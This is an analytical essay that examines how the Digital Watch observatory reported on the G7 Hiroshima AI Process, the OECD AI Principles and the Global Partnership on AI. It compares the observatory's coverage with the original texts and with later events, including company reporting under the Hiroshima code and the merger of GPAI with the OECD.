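# How Digital Watch covers the G7 Hiroshima AI Process, the OECD AI Principles and the Global Partnership on AI

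## What Digital Watch is and which AI governance groups it follows

Digital Watch is an online observatory of digital policy, run from Geneva. It publishes news, newsletters and reference pages for diplomats and others who follow international negotiations on technology. Its subjects include three AI efforts led by limited groups of states: the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), and the AI Principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted in 2019.

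### Who runs it, and from where

The Geneva Internet Platform, a Swiss policy forum, launched Digital Watch on 28 September 2015 with the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet. The Internet Society's announcement (2015) described a tool for diplomats who found internet governance too scattered to follow. It listed 42 issues, 158 organisations and 335 policy documents at launch. Digital Watch now has more than 30 experts covering more than 50 issues, and calls itself a "neutral one-stop shop" for digital policy.

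Several organisations are behind Digital Watch. According to the Geneva Internet Platform's *About GIP*, the Swiss foreign ministry and federal communications office set up the platform in 2014. They sit on its steering committee with the canton of Geneva. DiploFoundation, a non-profit that trains diplomats, operates the platform and publishes the newsletters. The governments of Malta and Switzerland established the foundation in 2002, according to Digital Watch's profile *DiploFoundation*.

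DiploFoundation's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) puts the year's income at about €3.15 million but does not divide it by funder, so the Swiss share is unknown. The foundation names Malta, the Swiss development agency, the European Union, the Ford Foundation and the US mission in Geneva among the backers of particular projects. A former Swiss ambassador chairs its board. The foundation also wrote that in 2024 the platform was "contributing directly to Switzerland's foreign policy goals in the digital sphere", even though the platform is presented as a neutral space.

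This position might incline Digital Watch towards Geneva. The Geneva Internet Platform's *Where technology meets humanity* says the Swiss offices created the platform "for strengthening Geneva's role as a digital hub", and Geneva's influence on digital policy comes largely from the UN bodies and diplomatic missions there. Digital Watch's staff brief those missions every month, so it has good reason to follow UN processes closely, and perhaps to treat the UN as the natural home for global rules. DiploFoundation's mission gives it a similar reason, because it exists to give small and developing states more influence, and those states have a vote in the UN General Assembly but no seat in the G7.

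The choice of events fits this expectation. In its report on 2023, DiploFoundation described live reporting from, among others, the UN Security Council, the UN General Assembly, the UN's Internet Governance Forum and a conference of the UN's trade and development body. None of the events it described was a G7, OECD or GPAI meeting. Limited access may explain this as well as preference does, because G7 ministers mostly negotiate behind closed doors.

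The founding governments also have ties to two of the three groups. Switzerland belongs to the OECD, and both Switzerland and Malta are now members of GPAI. All of this is reason to look for a slant, but only reading the articles can show whether one exists.

### What each format can show

Digital Watch publishes far more short news updates than any other format. DiploFoundation counted more than 3,000 in 2024. Each update condenses one event into a few paragraphs, and pages such as *Australia raises concerns over AI misuse on X* end by inviting readers to ask the foundation's chatbot for more information. The updates are good evidence that the editors noticed an event and when they did, but they leave little room for the editors' interpretation.

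The weekly newsletter, which started in 2020 and had 48 issues in 2024, contains more opinion. The 2023 issues on the G7 carry the name of Stephanie Borg Psaila, DiploFoundation's director of digital policy. Each opens with a long "highlight", followed by a roundup of shorter items and a calendar. Many roundup items end with comment, separated from the news by the heading "Why is it relevant?". For example, Digital Watch's *DW Weekly #109* (2023) reports a US senator's bill for a task force that would review AI policy and dissolve after 18 months, then comments under this heading that setting up the task force could take longer than its work.

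The heading is useful but has two limitations. First, some passages under it are purely factual. The same issue explains the relevance of a Brazilian block on the messaging app Telegram by noting that Brazil had blocked Telegram and WhatsApp before. Second, and more important for AI governance, the highlight has no such heading, so readers must separate reporting from opinion themselves. Digital Watch's *DW Weekly #108* (2023), the May issue with the task force, and Digital Watch's *DW Weekly #134* (2023) all cover the G7 in the highlight. Issue 134 covers the G7's Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct, two voluntary texts for developers of advanced AI. It accurately quotes a clause on privacy and copyright, and in the next sentence calls it "probably not specific enough to provoke change".

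The monthly newsletter, which had ten issues in 2024 in English and French, is closer to an essay. In June 2023, it opened its account of the AI debate with the image of a board game and asked who was holding the dice (Digital Watch, 2023). An issue like this shows how the editors interpreted the whole month, but it is a poor source for the wording of a document.

Students who rely only on Digital Watch's profiles of organisations can get outdated information, whatever its newsletters have reported since. In December 2025, *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* still listed 29 members and did not mention that GPAI had joined forces with the OECD 17 months earlier. The OECD profile, *Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development*, did not mention the AI Principles in November 2025, although a page from about 2020 on a Digital Watch subsite had described their origin in some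 detail.

### Event reports and the use of AI

Event reports are the longest format and the one in which AI tools do most of the writing. DiploFoundation first used its system, DiploAI, for live reporting at a UN Security Council session in May 2023. The system transcribes speech, retrieves related material and generates summaries. The foundation calls the approach hybrid because human experts work alongside the system. By December 2023 the system had produced 127 session reports from a single UN trade conference. In October 2024 Switzerland supported its use for two more Security Council sessions. According to the Swiss site A Plus for Peace, the reason was that official records of Council meetings can take several weeks to appear and delegations with few staff cannot watch hundreds of hours of video.

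It is unclear how much checking people do. The foundation's profile mentions "human quality control", but *Bottom-up AI and the right to be humanly imperfect*, a Digital Watch session report from December 2023, carries a disclaimer that DiploAI generated the text automatically, that it appears as the system provided it, including spelling mistakes, and that nobody can guarantee its accuracy. The disclaimer is the safer basis for judging the coverage.

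Digital Watch's *Open Forum #30 High Level Review of AI Governance Including the Discussion* (2025), a report from June 2025, covers a panel on the groups discussed here, with speakers from the OECD, India, the European Commission, Meta and the accounting firm EY. It includes a summary, a longer report, a transcript, and lists of agreements, disagreements and open questions. The transcript contains several errors. The name of EY's speaker, Ansgar Koene, appears as "Ansuga Kone", and ChatGPT appears as "CHAP-GPT". The moderator, Yoichi Iida, is described as a former "Assistant Prime Minister" of a Japanese ministry, a post that no ministry has, and the summary repeats this error. Halfway through an answer by the Indian official Abhishek Singh, a sentence welcomes everyone to "this session of the Global South", which appears to be a software error.

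A wrong figure or a dropped "not" would be harder to spot than slips like these, so a claim in an event report needs a second source before it can be attributed to a speaker. The summaries also tend to overstate agreement. This one reports a "high level of consensus" among five panellists who had mostly taken turns describing their own programmes.

The format has changed since. *Information Quality and Integrity* (2026), a Digital Watch session report from May 2026, attaches numbered references to its statements, apparently so that readers can trace them to the transcript. Digital Watch also uses AI beyond event reports. In 2024, DiploFoundation wrote of "AI-assisted curation" across the observatory. Readers often cannot tell how much of a short update from 2024 or later was written by a person. The 2023 weeklies have a named author, which makes their judgements easier to attribute.

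### The G7, the OECD, GPAI and the United Nations

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre linked to NATO, describes it as an informal group in which the European Union has participated fully since 1981 without counting as one of the seven. Leaders meet once a year and ministers more often. Their agreements on AI are not legally binding, and each member can decide whether to follow the group's policies, as Digital Watch's *G7* explains.

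The OECD, founded in 1961 and based in Paris, has 38 member countries, most of them wealthy. It collects data, compares national policies and issues recommendations, which are not legally binding. CSISAC, the council that represents civil society in the OECD's digital work, argues that the recommendations carry weight because the OECD drafts them by consensus, which can turn them into standards in practice. The OECD adopted its AI Principles as a recommendation in May 2019, and non-member countries can also commit to them. A month later, leaders of the G20, which includes China, India and Brazil, endorsed AI principles based on the OECD's.

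GPAI began in 2020 with 15 founding members, as a forum for governments and experts to work on practical AI projects. It does not write rules. It had 44 member countries after it joined with the OECD in July 2024, and the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* listed 46 and the European Union by mid-2026. New members must adhere to the OECD AI Principles, pay €20,000 a year and get the consent of all existing members. Senegal is the only African member, and China does not belong to the partnership.

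The United Nations has 193 member states, nearly every country in the world, and each has one vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly's resolutions are recommendations. It adopted its first resolution devoted to AI in March 2024, which Digital Watch's *DW Weekly #152* (2024) called a "key stride" towards a global framework. A UN treaty would bind the states that ratified it, but the UN has not yet adopted a general treaty on AI.

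| Body | Who belongs | Legal force of its AI texts |
|---|---|---|
| G7 | 7 countries, with the EU taking part | None; members choose whether to follow |
| OECD | 38 countries; others may adhere to the AI Principles | None; a recommendation |
| GPAI | 46 countries and the EU | Makes no rules; members must adhere to the OECD AI Principles |
| UN | 193 countries | None for General Assembly resolutions; treaties bind states that ratify them |

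A story about the G7, the OECD or GPAI often involves one of the others, because their memberships overlap and they share work. Every G7 country belongs to the OECD, every OECD country now belongs to GPAI, and all of these countries belong to the UN. In April 2023 the G7's digital ministers looked to the OECD for policy analysis of generative AI and to GPAI for practical projects. The OECD later built the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a questionnaire that companies use to report how they apply the G7's Code of Conduct.

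Plurilateral governance means rules or cooperation agreed by a limited group of states. It covers the G7, the OECD and GPAI, even though GPAI has 46 member countries, because existing members decide who joins. UN-centred governance means rules or cooperation developed in UN bodies, where all member states can take part. The distinction concerns who takes part rather than legal force, since the G7's Code of Conduct and the General Assembly's resolution are both voluntary. Global Partners Digital (2023), a human rights organisation that surveyed AI initiatives in October 2023, drew a similar line between "UN-driven" efforts and those led by groups of states. It named four efforts in the second group and found that only two sought binding rules, the Council of Europe's treaty and the EU's AI Act.

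Digital Watch does not keep to these terms. The headline of issue 108, in April 2023, said ChatGPT would be on the "multilateral agenda" at the G7 summit. This is normal usage, since any cooperation among several states can be called multilateral, but the word in a Digital Watch article does not necessarily mean that the UN is involved.

### How to judge the coverage

A fair test of Digital Watch starts with checking the facts it reported, such as dates, members and the content of documents, against the originals. For example, it gave the OECD 36 members in the older profile from about 2020 and 38 in the later one, both correct at the time. The weekly of 1 May 2023 gave 37, which had been out of date since Costa Rica joined in 2021. That error doesn't affect anything else in the article, but an error about whether a text is binding would be more serious.

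Interpretation needs a different standard. When the newsletter called a G7 declaration a letdown, or a clause too vague, readers can compare that reading with the original text to judge whether it was reasonable, and with later events to see whether the prediction held up. A sensible forecast can still turn out wrong, because a writer in October 2023 could not know which companies would report on the Code of Conduct in 2025.

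The pages that survive online and in web archives are a sample of Digital Watch's very large output, and some exist only in copies from a particular month. Digital Watch may therefore have covered a given G7 meeting or OECD revision in one of its thousands of updates even if no article on it turns up. An omission from a surviving page is stronger evidence, but only about that page. The GPAI profile, for example, did not mention the merger in December 2025, but the newsletters may have reported it on the day it happened.

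## The Hiroshima AI Process, from the 2023 summit to company reports

The Hiroshima AI Process is the G7's work on advanced AI, mainly large general-purpose models and systems that generate text and images. It began at the summit Japan hosted in Hiroshima in May 2023 and produced the Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct that October. Since 2025, companies have published reports on how they apply the code. Digital Watch's writers followed the 2023 negotiations closely and were skeptical.

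### April to October 2023

The G7's digital ministers met in Japan on 29 and 30 April 2023. In Digital Watch's newsletter, Stephanie Borg Psaila credited them with firm plans on cross-border data flows but found only a "vague, non-committal plan" for generative AI. The text she quoted supports her description, as the ministers planned discussions "which could include topics such as" transparency and disinformation.

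She probably misread the one commitment she did find, support for "interoperable tools for trustworthy AI", as meaning that AI tools should work together seamlessly. The ministers more likely meant standards, risk frameworks and other instruments that would work across borders. Her next sentence, on standards and governance frameworks, comes closer to this. The distinction matters because compatibility between national rules later became one of the main arguments for the process.

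Three weeks later the leaders launched the process in Hiroshima. Digital Watch's *DW Weekly #112* (2023) opened by saying that the G7 had made "negligible progress" on AI, and its lead story covered the US Senate testimony of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Later in the issue, it placed the process "at the forefront of tackling generative AI". Both statements are defensible, because the leaders had agreed on a working group and named some of its subjects, including disinformation and copyright, but had not decided what companies should do. The newsletter pointed out that most governments were not ready to legislate either.

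The June monthly covered the G7 near the end of a survey that began with ten jurisdictions. Digital Watch reused the weekly's sentence about the new dialogue almost word for word, but added that ministers were to report results by the end of 2023. They met that deadline, so "negligible" looks harsh in hindsight. The essay was more enthusiastic about "bottom-up AI", meaning open systems that leave people in control of their knowledge, and cited DiploFoundation's AI work as proof that this is feasible.

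Digital Watch's *DW Weekly #127* (2023), written by Pavlina Ittelson, head of DiploFoundation's US branch, appeared on 11 September, after the ministers had agreed to develop a code of conduct. It correctly described the planned code as "nonbinding". One paragraph later, under the heading "Why is this relevant?", it said the code "would require companies to take responsibility" for their AI and to put cybersecurity and risk management systems in place. A voluntary code cannot require this, so anyone who skipped to that paragraph would have misunderstood the code's legal force.

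Digital Watch's October monthly was clearer. It grouped the code with voluntary ones from Japan and Canada, as part of a trend of "using voluntary guidelines until regulations are enacted". The word "until" is slightly too strong, because it implies that regulations will follow. In their statement of 7 September 2023, G7 ministers hoped their work would guide later regulation, but they left each jurisdiction free to choose laws, voluntary commitments or a mixture, so the voluntary stage could be permanent in some countries.

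### How the two texts work

The G7 leaders issued the Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct on 30 October 2023. In their statement that day, they promised to review and update both as the technology changed.

Each of the 11 principles is a one-sentence instruction. Under the first two, developers should find and reduce risks from development to use, and deal with vulnerabilities and misuse that appear after release. The next four cover public reporting of what a system can and cannot do, sharing information about incidents, published risk management policies, and security against outside attackers and insiders. The remaining five cover labelling AI-generated content, safety research, work on problems such as climate change and health, technical standards, and data handling.

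The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* turns the same 11 points into actions and adds guidance on how to carry them out. It is "voluntary guidance" for developers of the most advanced systems, and the G7 asks them to follow it "in line with a risk-based approach", taking more precautions where the danger is greater. In a statement of 1 December 2023, G7 ministers extended the principles to everyone who builds, supplies or uses advanced AI, "when and as applicable", and added a twelfth on digital literacy and cooperation. They also said that the effort should depend on an organisation's role, so a company training a large model has far more to do than a shop that runs a chatbot on it.

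The ministers' September statement contained a draft of ten principles, which Digital Watch's weekly did not describe. The negotiators changed the draft before releasing the final list less than eight weeks later. They inserted "risk-based approach" into the principle on risk management policies, dropped environmental risks from the one on research, and qualified the one on watermarking with "where technically feasible". They also added an eleventh principle, on personal data and intellectual property. In September the ministers had promised only to keep considering those issues.

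### Two provisions in the original and in the newsletter

Under the principle on content authentication, developers should "develop and deploy reliable content authentication and provenance mechanisms, where technically feasible", so that users can identify AI-generated content. Provenance means a record of where content came from. The principle's example is watermarking, which embeds a signal in a text or image to mark it as machine-made.

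Digital Watch reproduced this nearly word for word on 30 October, including the qualifier "where technically feasible". In the monthly newsletter that followed, it left out the qualifier and wrote of "a commitment to ensuring transparency". The omission makes the principle sound firmer than it is, since the qualifier allows developers to skip watermarking if they consider it unworkable.

The official principle on data reads, "Implement appropriate data input measures and protections for personal data and intellectual property." The newsletter quoted a fuller sentence of guidance, which encourages organisations to adopt "appropriate safeguards" and to respect privacy and copyright. Neither sentence specifies which safeguards are appropriate or whether a developer may train a model on copyrighted work without permission, so Borg Psaila's complaint that the provision was not specific enough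 is fair.

Her praise for the watermarking provision is consistent with her criticism of the one on data, even though both leave a great deal to the developer's judgement. An outsider can at least test whether users can recognise a company's AI-generated images, but the sentence on privacy and copyright contains nothing comparable to test.

In November, the monthly reported that provisions on privacy and copyright "are criticised for their vagueness", without naming a critic. The passage follows her opinion in the weekly so closely that the critic was probably Digital Watch itself, but readers would have taken it for a report of what others thought.

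### The comparisons with the EU and the OECD

Borg Psaila also called the risk-based element a "notable similarity" with the EU's AI Act, which was still under negotiation at the time. The similarity is limited, because the Act is a law that sets obligations for AI systems according to their level of risk, while the G7 code leaves developers to assess the risk and decide what to do about it.

Digital Watch had already reported that more than 115 civil society organisations objected in September 2023 to a draft clause of the Act that would have let developers decide for themselves whether their systems were high-risk. The organisations regarded this as a loophole, but it is how the G7 code normally works. The newsletter did not mislead readers about the difference in legal force, since it called the G7's approach "(much) softer" and quoted the EU's view that the texts would complement "legally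 binding rules".

The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* examines where the later reporting system and the EU's rules overlap and differ. On the page where companies' reports appear, the OECD warns that taking part "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks".

The newsletter's claim that the texts in some instances go "a few steps further" than the OECD AI Principles is better supported. The OECD's 2019 text sets out general values such as transparency and accountability, and the G7 ministers described their work as building on it. Watermarking was a good example of a further step, and safeguards against insider threats would have been another. However, the G7 texts went further only in their level of detail, and their principles at first addressed only developers of advanced AI systems, a much smaller group than the OECD principles address.

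### From the code to company reports

Whether the code was too vague to provoke change depends on what happened after October 2023. At first, nobody could find out who was following it. On 1 December the ministers announced that they would develop "monitoring tools and mechanisms" with the OECD's help, and that a website would list the organisations that committed to the code.

Italy chaired the G7 in 2024 and asked the OECD to design the system. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase* (2024) counts 20 organisations from ten countries in a trial that ran from July to September. The companies that would later report also helped write the questions. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* names Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the task force's members, along with research bodies and the non-profit SaferAI.

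The Reporting Framework opened on 7 February 2025, according to *News & Updates* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. It had 39 questions under seven themes and no page limit. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) named 13 companies that had committed to take part. Seven were Japanese telecoms, electronics and internet firms, and most of the others were large US developers.

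CADE, a civil society project led by DiploFoundation, covered the launch in *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. The article presented the system as the first global framework "to monitor how organisations apply" the code, and emphasised transparency, a standard format and global consistency. "Monitor" overstates what the system does, since companies describe themselves. The article is much closer to the OECD's own presentation than to the sceptical weeklies of 2023, but CADE is separate from Digital Watch, so it doesn't show how the observatory itself treated the launch.

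The first 19 reports appeared on 22 April 2025, according to *Hiroshima AI Process* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a US research group. *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also gives April. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, puts publication at the beginning of May. It is the most detailed independent study of the first round and draws on the 24 reports available by late November 2025, 110 survey responses, and interviews with people who had designed, used or advised on the framework.

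Japanese organisations submitted nine of the 24 reports and US organisations seven. Canada and Germany had two each, and Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea one each. The other three G7 countries, France, Italy and the United Kingdom, had none, although the French developer Mistral AI had sat on the task force. The organisations that submitted reports included model developers, cloud and telecoms companies, IT consultants and a few very small firms. Eighteen of them had 250 or more employees.

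Chinese developers cannot take part, because an organisation must be based in an OECD or GPAI member country or in a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD AI Principles, and China is none of these.

### What the reports reveal

The reports show which committees companies have for managing risk, whether they hire people to attack their models before release, and which outside standards they follow. But Bogen and colleagues found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. They described safety tests but rarely gave results, such as error rates.

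The findings on privacy are directly relevant to Borg Psaila's prediction. Companies tended to answer that they had privacy policies but said little about what those policies involved, such as how they obscured personal details in training data. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions, many of which asked only whether an organisation did something. The privacy provision was itself vague, which seems to have made the question vague and the answers too.

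The code, through the Reporting Framework, gave companies an occasion to disclose information, and they did. It is much less certain that they have also changed their conduct. Participants reported that writing the reports helped them clarify responsibilities and find gaps in their policies. That is a modest change, but the evidence for it comes from the companies themselves, and nobody has compared their practices before and after.

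The framework does not include outside verification. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links. They "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", and a listing is not a certification. The OECD may remove an organisation that acts inconsistently with its report, but someone else would first have to discover the inconsistency.

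For this reason, the OECD claims too much in its summary of the first round. The OECD (2025) announced that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, based on the developers' own reports of those steps. *How are AI developers managing risks?*, the study behind the announcement, is more careful and presents "preliminary insights" from 20 submissions.

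### The dispute over voluntary reporting

Supporters of the framework reasonably argue that seven governments with very different views on regulation were unlikely to agree on a binding code, but could all accept a common questionnaire. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, treat the G7's package as a promising sign of international alignment. A company that sells in several countries can use one report to explain itself to all of them, and the OECD designed the questions to fit with existing risk management standards. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, the software company Salesforce argues that reporting reduces fragmentation between regimes and helps a firm stand out. Business customers can use the reports to choose suppliers, and developers can use them to learn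 from one another.

Most of these benefits depend on readers comparing the reports, which they mostly could not do in the first round. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with information on particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Some developers under heavy public scrutiny gave short answers and linked to documents on their own websites, which they can change at any time. Bogen and colleagues warned that observers might see the exercise as public relations. They call the framework a significant advance but want the OECD to ask for more detail and some numbers.

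But companies also have the most reason to fear comparison. A firm with strong practices gains little from reporting if readers cannot tell it apart from a weak one, while a weak firm can choose not to report if the comparison becomes too sharp. University of Tokyo researchers encountered this problem when they interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants. According to the OECD's *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, these participants had five different audiences in mind for their reports. The researchers' proposal to rank or score the reports met with objections. Reports in a voluntary system can probably become somewhat more comparable before companies start to leave, but nobody knows how much.

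Version 2.0, which the OECD (2026) launched on 28 May 2026, is a cautious test of this. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers, so readers can count how many organisations claim a practice and see how each describes it. Model developers, application developers and companies that only deploy AI can focus on the questions relevant to them. More than 50 organisations pledged to report, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Anthropic, Google and NTT all reported in 2025 but were not on the list.

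The OECD's blog post *Inside AI risk management*, published on 23 November 2026, counted 31 reports submitted between June and September, compared with 25 in all of 2025. Reporting therefore grew faster than a comparison of the totals shows, though at least 20 of the organisations that had pledged did not report in those months. Reports submitted by 15 January 2027 will still count towards the OECD's next full analysis.

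The new format has already produced more precise information on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Twenty of them reported specific practices for identifying the risks, but only eight described assessments that go beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach. One of the eight is a business with fewer than ten employees, so size does not explain the difference. With open-ended questions, the six organisations that reported no specific practices for identifying the risks would probably have gone unnoticed. The OECD does not check whether the other twenty do what they describe.

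## The OECD AI Principles and the merger of GPAI with the OECD

The OECD AI Principles predate the Hiroshima AI Process and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which both build on them. The OECD adopted the Principles in May 2019, changed their definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the wider text in May 2024. In July 2024, GPAI merged with the OECD after its members had failed to agree on new terms for its secretariat. Digital Watch covered the adoption and revision of the Principles in short updates that closely follow the OECD's account. Its profiles of the two organisations explain more but are out of date.

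### Five principles and five recommendations

More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and universities worked on the content of the principles in four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019. Ministers adopted them on 22 May 2019 as the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). According to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first signatories were the 36 countries then in the OECD plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

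The five values-based principles are for everyone involved with AI, especially the organisations that build and run it. AI should benefit people and the planet, and respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system and be able to challenge its results. Systems should be robust, secure and safe, and the organisations that build and run them should be accountable for how they work. The five recommendations are for governments to invest in research, widen access to data and computing power, adapt their regulations, prepare workers for change and cooperate internationally.

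The Recommendation is not legally binding, but the OECD expects adherents (the governments that have signed up and the EU) to do their best to carry it out. *Evolving with innovation*, an OECD blog post on the 2024 revision, defends this approach by arguing that each country can adapt the Principles to its own circumstances and at its own pace.

The effect of the OECD AI Principles is hard to measure. The OECD tracks progress mainly through a survey that governments fill in themselves. In an April 2024 report to its Council, the OECD (2024) counted 41 adherents with a national AI strategy and concluded that adherents were implementing the Principles. But many of those governments would probably have written a strategy without the Principles. Laws that borrow the OECD's wording are better evidence. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention both use the OECD's definition of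 an AI system.

### The new definition of November 2023

The original definition described an AI system as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and making "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". This description fit a credit-scoring program better than a chatbot. A chatbot produces text, which is not obviously any of the three, and its developers do not specify every objective it acquires in training.

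The OECD Council adopted the current definition of an AI system on 8 November 2023, nine days after the G7 issued its Code of Conduct. The Council added "content" to the list of outputs and allowed for objectives that are "explicit or implicit". An AI system is now defined as one that infers from its input how to generate its output. The Council also recognised that some systems keep adapting after deployment, and changed the word "real" to "physical" in describing environments.

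The Council's short edit in 2023 did not change the ten principles and recommendations. But it has probably had more legal effect than the longer revision that followed, because European legislators copied it into binding texts.

### The revision of May 2024

On 3 May 2024 ministers revised the principles and recommendations. The OECD (2024) announced that the new text would "more directly address" problems of privacy, intellectual property, safety and information integrity. The OECD's current *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* differs from the original much more on some of these subjects than on others.

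| Subject | 2019 text | 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk" | Adds security risks, and mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks undue harm or behaves in undesired ways |
| Information integrity | No provision | Organisations should address misinformation and disinformation "amplified by AI", and mechanisms should strengthen information integrity "where technically feasible", with respect for freedom of expression |
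| Privacy | Among the values to respect and the risks to manage | The same, with "privacy" added to the heading of a principle |
| Intellectual property | Only in the preamble, among existing laws relevant to AI | Also in the list of risks to manage |

The OECD added provisions on safety and information integrity. Under the most concrete one, people must be able to override or decommission a system that is already running, though the words "as appropriate" leave a lot to the operator. The provision on information integrity applies "where technically feasible", the same qualifier the G7 had attached to watermarking six months earlier, but the Principles still do not mention watermarking.

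The OECD promised more on privacy and intellectual property in its announcement than the revised text contains. The wording on privacy hardly changed, and the revision added only a few words on intellectual property. Like the G7's code, the revised text leaves open whether developers may train models on copyrighted work.

The revision also changed what organisations should disclose. They should now describe a system's capabilities and limitations, and give plain information about the data and logic behind a result so that the people affected can understand it. In 2019 this information was meant for people who wanted to challenge a result. The new provision covers more people but is weaker, because it applies only "where feasible and useful".

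In *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, an analysis for Digital Policy Alert, Giardini and Fritz (2024) describe this change in reverse, writing that the plain information now relates to challenging results rather than understanding them. Their analysis is more useful on the OECD's transfer of risk management and the tracing of data and decisions from the principle on safety to the one on accountability. When they sorted national AI rules under the new headings, the share relating to accountability rose to 32%, although no country had changed its rules. Anyone who compares such figures from before and after May 2024 could mistake the rise for a trend in regulation.

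Other additions concern environmental sustainability, cooperation with suppliers and users on managing risk, and compatibility between countries' rules. The OECD must report on the Principles again by May 2029.

The number of adherents is uncertain. The OECD counted 46 countries in December 2023 (its 38 members and eight others) and 47 adherents, including the EU, in May 2024. Its overview of the Principles still gave 47 in August 2026, but that seems too low. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) reported in June 2025 that Saudi Arabia had joined and was one of ten adherents outside the OECD, which makes the total at least 48.

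### What Digital Watch reported about the Principles

Digital Watch's *OECD Council adopts AI recommendations*, its update on the 2019 adoption, correctly summarises all five principles and all five recommendations in one paragraph. It does not say which countries had signed or that the text is not binding. Careful readers might guess the second point from the wording, since governments "are invited" to invest in research and "are encouraged" to help people gain skills. Another short item, *OECD launches AI policy observatory and announces co-operation with EU*, reported the opening of the OECD's online database of AI policies, which the OECD now uses to track the Principles.

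The update on the 2024 revision is a better test because we can compare it with the OECD's announcement. Digital Watch's *OECD updates its AI Principles* seems to have appeared within about a week of that announcement, since a repost on the site Hi-Network, *OECD updates its AI Principles* (2024), is dated 10 May. Digital Watch correctly gave the number of adherents as 47, including the EU, named the ministerial meeting and listed most of the subjects the revision covered.

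However, readers could not tell from Digital Watch's account what had changed. It summarized the new provision on overriding, repairing and decommissioning systems, which the OECD put first in its own list of changes, as "addressing safety concerns". It did not separate new provisions from old ones or mention that the definition of an AI system had changed six months earlier. It again left out that the Principles are not binding and, like the OECD, presented privacy and intellectual property as risks that the revision would help to reduce.

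The larger problem is that Digital Watch repeated an OECD official's opinion without attributing it. In the announcement, the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, called the Principles "a global reference point for AI policymaking". Digital Watch wrote that the revisions "serve as a global reference for AI policymaking". It also called the revision "a significant step forward" without giving a reason. The first claim is defensible, given how many governments use the OECD's definition, but Digital Watch should have told readers that it came from the head of the organisation.

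This is very different from the weekly newsletters of 2023, in which Stephanie Borg Psaila quoted clauses from the G7 texts and judged them one at a time. The short format explains some of the difference, but not the omission of the word "non-binding", which would have fit.

### How GPAI came to join the OECD

GPAI began as a proposal by Canada and France, which published a mandate for an International Panel on AI in December 2018 and announced GPAI in 2019. It started on 15 June 2020 with 14 countries and the EU as founding members, according to the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026). The 14 countries were the seven G7 countries and Australia, India, Korea, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore and Slovenia.

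The OECD housed GPAI's secretariat from the beginning, under an agreement with Canada and France that was due to end in December 2023. According to a concept note that the secretariat prepared for GPAI's members (GPAI, 2024), the members tried and failed to negotiate a new agreement in 2023, so they extended the old one to 30 June 2024. A working group, initially of 18 members, then proposed two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or it could form a joint partnership with the OECD and keep the GPAI name.

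GPAI's executive council chose the joint partnership on 7 March 2024. It approved the final details on 26 June and gave ministers until 28 June to object, two days before the hosting agreement ran out. The OECD (2024) announced the result at a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July as a "renewed vision for GPAI" and did not mention the failed negotiations. The members may well have believed in this vision, but they also had to decide before the agreement expired.

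Cost and duplication were strong arguments for merging. The OECD already had its own AI staff, expert network and working party of governments, and most GPAI members also belonged to the OECD. A single secretariat, funded mainly from the OECD's core budget, would replace two overlapping ones. Countries outside the OECD would pay €20,000 a year instead of the €54,000 members had been contributing, and OECD countries would pay no separate fee.

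The members also wanted broader participation. The merger raised GPAI's membership from 28 countries to 44, but all 16 new members belonged to the OECD and joined automatically. The same six countries from outside the OECD remained (Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore), so their share of the membership fell from about 21% to 14%. The lower fee could help to reverse this over time.

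### What changed for governments and experts

GPAI's main working body is now the Plenary, in which every member has a seat. It meets at least twice a year, approves the work programme and publications, and decides on new members. A Council of ministers gives general direction. Between meetings, a Steering Group of interested governments, experts and other representatives prepares proposals but cannot take decisions.

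The merger has had mixed results for the experts. GPAI's experts and the OECD's network now form one community of more than 500 members, which can contribute more directly to the OECD's policy work. Research centres in Paris, Montreal and Tokyo each have a seat on the Steering Group, but they attend the Plenary only as non-voting observers, as do business, civil society and trade unions.

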